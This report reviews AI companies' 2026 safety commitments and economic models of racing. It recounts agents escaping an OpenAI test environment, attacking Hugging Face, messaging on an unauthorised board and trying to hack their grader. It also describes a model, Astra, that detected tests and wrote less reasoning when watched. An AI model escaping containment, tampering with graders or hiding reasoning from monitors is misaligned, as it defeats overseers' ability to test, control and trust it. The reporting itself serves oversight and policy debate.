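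Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving what it calls a highly capable model. It uses the term for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
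| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match their level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

A race to the bottom would start in the last of these situations, where the old policy had appeared to require a pause. The promise to match careful competitors could help prevent such a race. Two companies that want to wait, but not alone, could wait together if each made this promise and could check on the other. But Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

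Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it. They point out that the old promise already had an exception in case rivals were careless, though Anthropic had let people believe it was firm. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They would rather a company be honest than leave in place a promise it was never going to follow. Still, they thought a pause would have warned the public in a way no report could, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises and add nothing in return.

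Anthropic added a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund complain, the company largely assesses itself.

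Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the 2023 pause letter, was harsher. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years, when they could have asked lawmakers to make their voluntary commitments law. This criticism fits Anthropic less well than its competitors, because Anthropic had supported California's SB 53. But Williams and Freund also thought that a company so sure it could not act alone should have pushed harder for a common rule.

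Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, so some customers evidently reward a safeguard. The pause commitment had no such following outside the small group of people who read safety policies. Anthropic revised its safety policy three more times by May 26, according to its list of versions.

### A request for rules like aviation's

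In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government oversight of frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared them to airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a qualified outside body to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Its power would cover only those four dangers, to prevent officials from favouring friends or punishing critics.

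Amodei explained his timing with the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the most important ones. Anthropic therefore asked only for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He thought its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown what form the dangers would take in cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks might soon follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that he thought even more aggressive regulation might become necessary.

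The same month, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code and proposing directions for research. One of its co-founders wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. This was not a promise to slow down or pause, and Anthropic kept developing new models.

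### OpenAI loses control of a test

Amodei's June proposal would have given the government power over releases. In July OpenAI had a serious accident with a model it had not released. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software, when they escaped the closed environment OpenAI had built for it. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

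The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the agents believed they would find some of the answers at Hugging Face, which means they were cheating. The damage was small, but a power to block releases would not have prevented it.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. Holland & Knight treats the pause as a response to the July incident. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) attributes the pause to Astra's own skill at hacking and says it lasted a few weeks while OpenAI tightened security and ran more tests. Both concerns probably played a part.

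This was a real and expensive act of restraint, and no law required it. But OpenAI then released Astra even though safety testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe. The testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. When Astra had information that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. A voluntary pause gives time for tests, but the company still decides what to do when the tests are inconclusive, and by then the pause has already cost it several weeks of sales.

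### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, Amodei went further than he had in June. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned publicly that week, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Amodei (2026) did not mention Coxon in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he agreed that developers had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He called this pacing, and stressed that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

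Two developments had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

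Amodei also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time could not do enough on their own for researchers to learn much about deception or cheating. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believed that an extra year or two of such work before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

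The plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of an evaluator, and cited banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

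Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. For example, a company might have to pass certain safety checks once its model could break into software at a given rate. The companies could also limit the computing power used for training, the kind of training they do, or how far they let AI improve AI. Competitors who agree to produce less or develop products more slowly may breach antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government to mediate or grant a waiver. He thought a law covering every American frontier company would work best, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate, but he did not want to wait for one.

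The last step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, and said it was at the edge of what is possible. Meanwhile, he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

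The newspaper's columnist doubted the comparison, because a satellite can count missiles but cannot see what a data centre is computing. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which they could not detect from a distance. The columnist's objection is strong against a treaty with China but weaker against an agreement among American companies, because evaluators inside each company could see what its computers were doing. This is probably why Amodei put evaluators first.

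Infobae objected that the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let other people watch it, and that every step that involved slowing down depended on someone else.

### Who agreed, and who saw a cartel

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier AI development. He said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, and that companies did not need an antitrust waiver to begin. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed some version of the idea.

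They agreed less than it seemed. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is almost the opposite of what Amodei had asked for. A model kept inside a company can still help build the next one, and the July accident happened before any release. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, because Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

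President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. DuPont is a partial example, but it had expected to profit from limits on CFCs. Trump's question therefore raises the same suspicion as Amodei's other critics did, that Anthropic also expected to profit.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The American Conservative made a similar argument, predicting that only large companies could afford the new obligations, though it noted that Amodei had not mentioned open-source models. It also questioned the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Anthropic has also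 hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

The effect on competition could go either way. Slowing development of the most advanced models would hold back the leaders and give other companies time to catch up, the opposite of what a cartel of leaders would want. But the cost of hosting evaluators would be hardest on small firms, unless the rules exempted them. The payment to Accenture is a more serious problem. Anthropic's own policy is to avoid outside reviewers who depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Accenture meets that standard because it has many other clients, but a contract worth $200 million a year still gives it a strong reason to keep its client happy.

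David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also answered Amodei, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses whether product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a faulty product causes, could work instead. Liability would help with ordinary accidents, but much less with a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt the company. In the same discussion, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, said Amodei's side faces a difficulty because nobody can measure the frontier precisely, which makes it hard to say how fast a company may advance it.

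### An accord without penalties

On September 29 technology leaders met Trump at the White House, and six of them signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amodei and Musk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

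The signatories promised four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

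The layers are sensible, and companies had already agreed to less useful measures. Including training improved on that summer's government review framework, which covered only models nearing release. It seems to be a direct response to the July accident. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

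But a company faces no penalty for ignoring the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, so each company can choose its evaluator and what to have evaluated. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord does not require the board committee or anyone else to stop a dangerous model.

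The accord also places no limit on speed, although Amodei, Musk and Altman, Brockman's colleague, had all said 17 days earlier that the industry should slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Huang's signature shows that the accord had little to do with pacing, because Nvidia earns more when AI companies train larger models.

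### Outside judgements of Anthropic

The best test of Anthropic's own controls that year came from METR, which on October 20 published a review of part of the company's latest risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

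METR's finding is reassuring only for now, because Anthropic is working to increase the models' abilities. The review is also some evidence against the complaint about METR's funding, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published it. Outsiders learned something from it that was not in the company's own report.

That same month, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, and critics read some of its wording as stopping states from blocking dangerous models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, then had a public exchange.

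Calvin's list included the bill, the dropped pause commitment, enormous contracts for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Calvin also cited a comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported SB 53, fought the Pentagon, refused to sell to companies based in China, filtered biological questions aggressively, and given 5 percent of its stock to a fund for the public benefit. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thought this delay had used up much of a lead of several months.

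Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Amodei's list and Calvin's are compatible. Almost every item on Amodei's either limits who may use Anthropic's models and for what, or delays one release. Calvin's is mostly about how fast Anthropic develops its next model, where Amodei could point to much less.

Amodei had written in September that Anthropic tried to put "prudence over profit". On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the February policy change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea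 Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark among the signatories. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they cannot all have wanted the same remedy. Few of them had seen Anthropic's safeguards from the inside, so their number is weak evidence about those safeguards. METR had seen them from the inside, and its judgement was milder and more specific. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, because it relies only on what Anthropic had published. Amodei's defence is the one Anthropic's founders gave in 2021, that a company has to be near the front to influence the others.

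### What Anthropic sold to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion, about 9 percent of the roughly $895 billion the company had committed to spend on computing. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the commitments would take more than 22 years to use up, so the company must expect to grow several times larger before they run out.

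Commitments like these make it more expensive to slow down. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $120 billion and a fixed computing bill of $100 billion makes a profit of $20 billion. If delaying a model costs it a tenth of its revenue, its profit falls by $12 billion, or 60 percent. A company that could cut its computing bill along with its sales would lose far less. Anthropic could use some of the spare computers for safety research, but that work brings in no revenue to pay for them.

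Anthropic warned investors about the conflict in the prospectus it filed on October 26. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the prospectus as listing among the risks that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. After these disclosures, investors who lost money because of a similar delay would find it harder to claim they had not been warned.

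Public shareholders have little formal power over such decisions, because the founders and the trust together largely decide who sits on the board. Shareholders also cannot require a public benefit corporation to earn as much as possible. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue if they think the directors have failed to weigh the company's public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But courts rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no personal conflict of interest. The same deference protects directors who decide to hurry, and people who own no shares cannot sue under this rule.

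The pressure is more likely to come through the share price. If a delay leads investors to sell, Anthropic will raise less from its next sale of shares, and its employees, who own stock, will be poorer. OpenAI's employees had a similar stake in 2023 when they forced their board to take Altman back. OpenAI postponed its planned share sale in 2026, so it does not yet have public shareholders.

### A six-week delay

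Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down a little on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei wanted the law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could add to, a clear change from the bill that had leaked in October. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they complied.

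Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and on matching the model's aims to its developers' intentions. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Six weeks is long enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind frontier models grows fivefold each year, which works out to about 20 percent in six weeks. The proposed 60-day wait would have more effect than the 14-day one. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, 48 days apart. At that pace, a company under the 60-day wait would often launch its next model before it could use the last one to speed up research.

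Tech Trenches doubts that the delay matters much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company itself decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Products went on sale as planned. The shares rose by about 7 percent that morning, though probably in part because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay was not entirely new to investors, who had read about it in the prospectus. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, but usually not over those in an essay.

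Embedded evaluators could answer some of these doubts by checking the schedule and the research. But Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee can see. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety wants to protect its trade secrets. The September promise was the one Anthropic called unconditional, and commercial interests had narrowed it within three months.

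Amodei still rejects a full pause. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic would find out, and whether Amodei would still object to a pause that included China. Such a pause would remove the first of Amodei's reasons, leaving only the other two.

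Amodei also claims that Anthropic's example already improves its competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible in a business where companies compete hard for a few researchers, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account, which supports his strategy. He concedes that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

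### What binds the companies

Most of what the companies offered in 2026 they could still take back. The table includes two older obligations for comparison.

| Undertaking | Who made it | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 | Large frontier developers | California can fine it up to $1 million per violation |
| Let a safety committee halt new models | OpenAI | California's attorney general can go to court |
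| Describe delays and risks truthfully in the prospectus | Anthropic | Investors can sue, but they cannot demand another delay |
| Publish risk reports every three to six months | Anthropic | No set penalty, and the board can change the policy |
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI | Public criticism, perhaps from the evaluators |
| Maintain the accord's four layers of control | Six companies | No penalty |
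| Delay training by six weeks and wait 14 days before using new models for research | Anthropic | No penalty |
| Pace the frontier | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind | They set no pace, so nobody can say whether they have broken it |

Even the first row binds Anthropic less than it seems to. The company wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin says that the legal document is the weaker of the two and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses new models internally, which is where a model would help to build its successor.

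## What models and experiments say about competition and care, 2013 to 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that a careful company stopping alone would only fall behind. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone with fewer AI companies. Economists have studied the question with mathematical models instead. They specify what each company wants and knows, then change the number of companies or the size of the prize and work out how fast each would go. The patent-race models of around 1980 did this for speed and spending, and newer models add a disaster that becomes more likely as companies hurry. These models show only what follows from their assumptions, and there is much less evidence on whether real companies behave that way.

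### How a race can erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which it assumes would be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

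A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety, *s*, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost match, at

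*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*).

If this value is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Adding teams reduces safety because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
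|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a leader who can see its rivals knows how far it must cut safety to stay ahead. Suppose its capability is 0.3 above the second team's and enmity is 1. If the leader chose safety of 0.5, the second team would choose slightly less than 0.2 and win. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, so that the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. When two teams are almost level, the leader must choose almost no safety to stay ahead.

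Neither result holds in every case. If rivals are fairly friendly and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

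Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams merge or build trust. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2018, when it promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI. Their result on information is a problem for proposals to have outside evaluators publish how far each company has got. But each team in this model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others, and that assumption matters a great deal.

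### Why a company might race toward a loss

In the 2013 model, precautions directly reduce speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

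They also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, they still race, even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Racing is still rational if a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one causes it.

Suppose three equal firms are racing, safe AGI is worth 90 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs each firm 200. If the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent, even the winner can expect only 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 200, or −26, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. A firm that stays in the race has a one in three chance of winning and can expect 18 − 80, or −62. If it quits and the others continue as before, it can expect −80, so it stays. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms in this position "may as well participate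 and hope to be the one that wins".

The loss of 80 appears whether the firm stays or quits, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly that, for countries, a shared risk of catastrophe cancels out of each country's choice and leaves only the fear of coming second. But the risk cancels out only if quitting doesn't change it. In the example, the firm should quit if its departure would reduce the risk from 40 percent to below 31 percent. Anthropic's founders and their critics have disagreed since 2021 about much the same question, which is how much one more company adds to the danger.

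This gives a less cynical explanation of why executives warn about AI while building it. They may want a common rule to free them from a race they dislike. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, because they might cut back on safety.

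### Launching too early and waiting too long

Competition can also make companies too slow to launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can launch a product now or test it first and launch later. The firms use similar technology, so if one product is unsafe, the other probably is too. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.

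Suppose a safe product earns its maker $100 million in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs $500 million in damages before the maker withdraws it. A product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and a firm that waits can run a test that is always right. Launching early loses an average of $20 million in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500), so two firms acting together would both wait.

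If the first to launch keeps 70 percent of the market instead of half, and there is a 72 percent chance that both products are safe, the extra 20 percent of the market is worth $14.4 million. That is too little to justify launching while the rival waits, because the early launch loses $20 million. But if the rival launches, the two firms share the market and the expected loss falls to $10 million each, so launching becomes worthwhile. Each firm will therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and rush if it expects the other to rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first to launch kept 80 percent, the advantage would be worth $21.6 million and both firms would rush whatever they expected the other to do.

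The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and only a launch can show whether a product is safe. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25 percent chance that they are unsafe. Tests reveal nothing, and the first firm to launch keeps only 55 percent of the market. If both firms launch, each can expect to make $12.5 million over the two periods. A firm that lets the other go first can expect $33.75 million, because it takes no risk and still gets 45 percent of the market if the product is safe. A firm that launches alone can expect to lose $8.75 million. Neither firm launches, even though the products are probably safe.

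Google's behaviour in 2022 fits both halves of this model. It held its chatbot back while OpenAI took the criticism, then hurried once it feared losing the market. In the model, though, a launch is "too early" or "too late" compared with the date that would earn the two firms the most together, which may not be the best date for the public. Choi and colleagues show that competition can cause a harmful early launch even when the firms' joint interest matches society's. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, limiting the harm to one period. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

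### When two rivals can watch each other

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why. Fudenberg also worked on the patent-race models of the 1980s.

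In their model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the more advanced firm advances further. Once both have stopped, the risk ends, and they go on earning from what they have built.

Suppose another month of development permanently raises a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival is level with it, and by 2 percent if its rival is far behind. The monthly risk of disaster starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month. A firm without a serious rival would stop after 10 months, when the risk reaches 2 percent and cancels out the gain. Two level firms would stop after 20 months at the latest, provided each sees at once when the other stops. By then, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone. In this example, competition at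 most doubles the time spent on dangerous work.

The result changes if each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is very long, a firm that stops may lose a lot of ground before its rival responds. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the delay is shorter, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat too far.

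The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop, whatever happens, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two sensible firms very rarely race forever. Faster news does not always help at moderate trust, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when news becomes faster still.

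In reality, a firm that slows down can usually speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) adds this possibility, citing Amodei's call for pacing. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. The firms can race or *pace*, which means roughly keeping to the speed of safety research. If a disaster is unlikely, they will only race. If it is fairly likely, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If it is very likely, only pacing can last.

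Firms may find it profitable to pace themselves only when the risk of disaster is already too high for everyone else. Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race and by 2 percent if both pace themselves by keeping to the speed of safety research. If racing carries the same risk of disaster every year, the two firms are jointly better off racing whenever that risk is below 2 percent. A company with such profits might accept a 1 percent chance each year of losing its business. If the disaster would also kill people who own none of its shares, few of them would accept that risk. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and note that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they also cared about the public's losses.

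They also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can develop capabilities in secret and reveal them later, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival reacts. This counts against Elon Musk's suggestion that companies could continue their research but withhold new abilities from the public.

It also seems to contradict the 2013 result that teams are safer when they know less. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model cannot punish or reward what it sees, so the leader can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other over time, information also lets one slow down knowing that the other will see it and may do the same. AI companies release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the later theoretical models are probably the better guide. But an evaluator might do harm by revealing that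 a rival is close behind without also showing that the rival is willing to slow down.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the effect of competition might be. Its model follows three companies through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and customers. Safety research gets 5 percent, and total computing power doubles every six months.

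A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before models become more dangerous, though it also means spending longer with models that are already risky. With these numbers, going slower reduces the danger on balance.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
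| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule here is the one that would earn the three companies the most in total, once they allow for the danger. After 69 months of growth, 0.06 percent of the companies' computing power is more than they had in total at the start, so the rule isn't a ban on research, though it looks like one. Modest cuts do much less. If all three halved the share of computing power they spend on research, from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff would last only about four months longer, because companies that go slower have more computing power by the time they reach each stage.

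The race is so fast because a company deciding alone needs a much larger reduction in risk to accept one more month of delay than it would if the companies decided together. Gan measures this reduction in the sum of the monthly risks over the whole takeoff. Under the common rule, a month's delay must lower that sum by at least 0.25 percentage points to make up for the wait for profits. A company deciding alone controls only a third of the danger, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. It needs another 7.5 points to make up for losing some of its chance of leading the market. The total is about 8.3 points, or 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together.

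The figure of 7.5 depends on how much a head start is worth. Gan assumes that the prize for leading the market is half of the industry's final value, and that a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time. If speed earned no prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If speed still earned the prize but each company took full account of the danger it adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent. The race is this fast only when speed earns a prize and companies don't take full account of the danger they add.

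This is also why one company's restraint achieves little. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what binding all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that if a firm can convince its rivals it will slow down, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond to a small step depends on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps, and at the chosen values they do not respond at all. The model offers little reason to expect Anthropic's six-week delay to slow its competitors.

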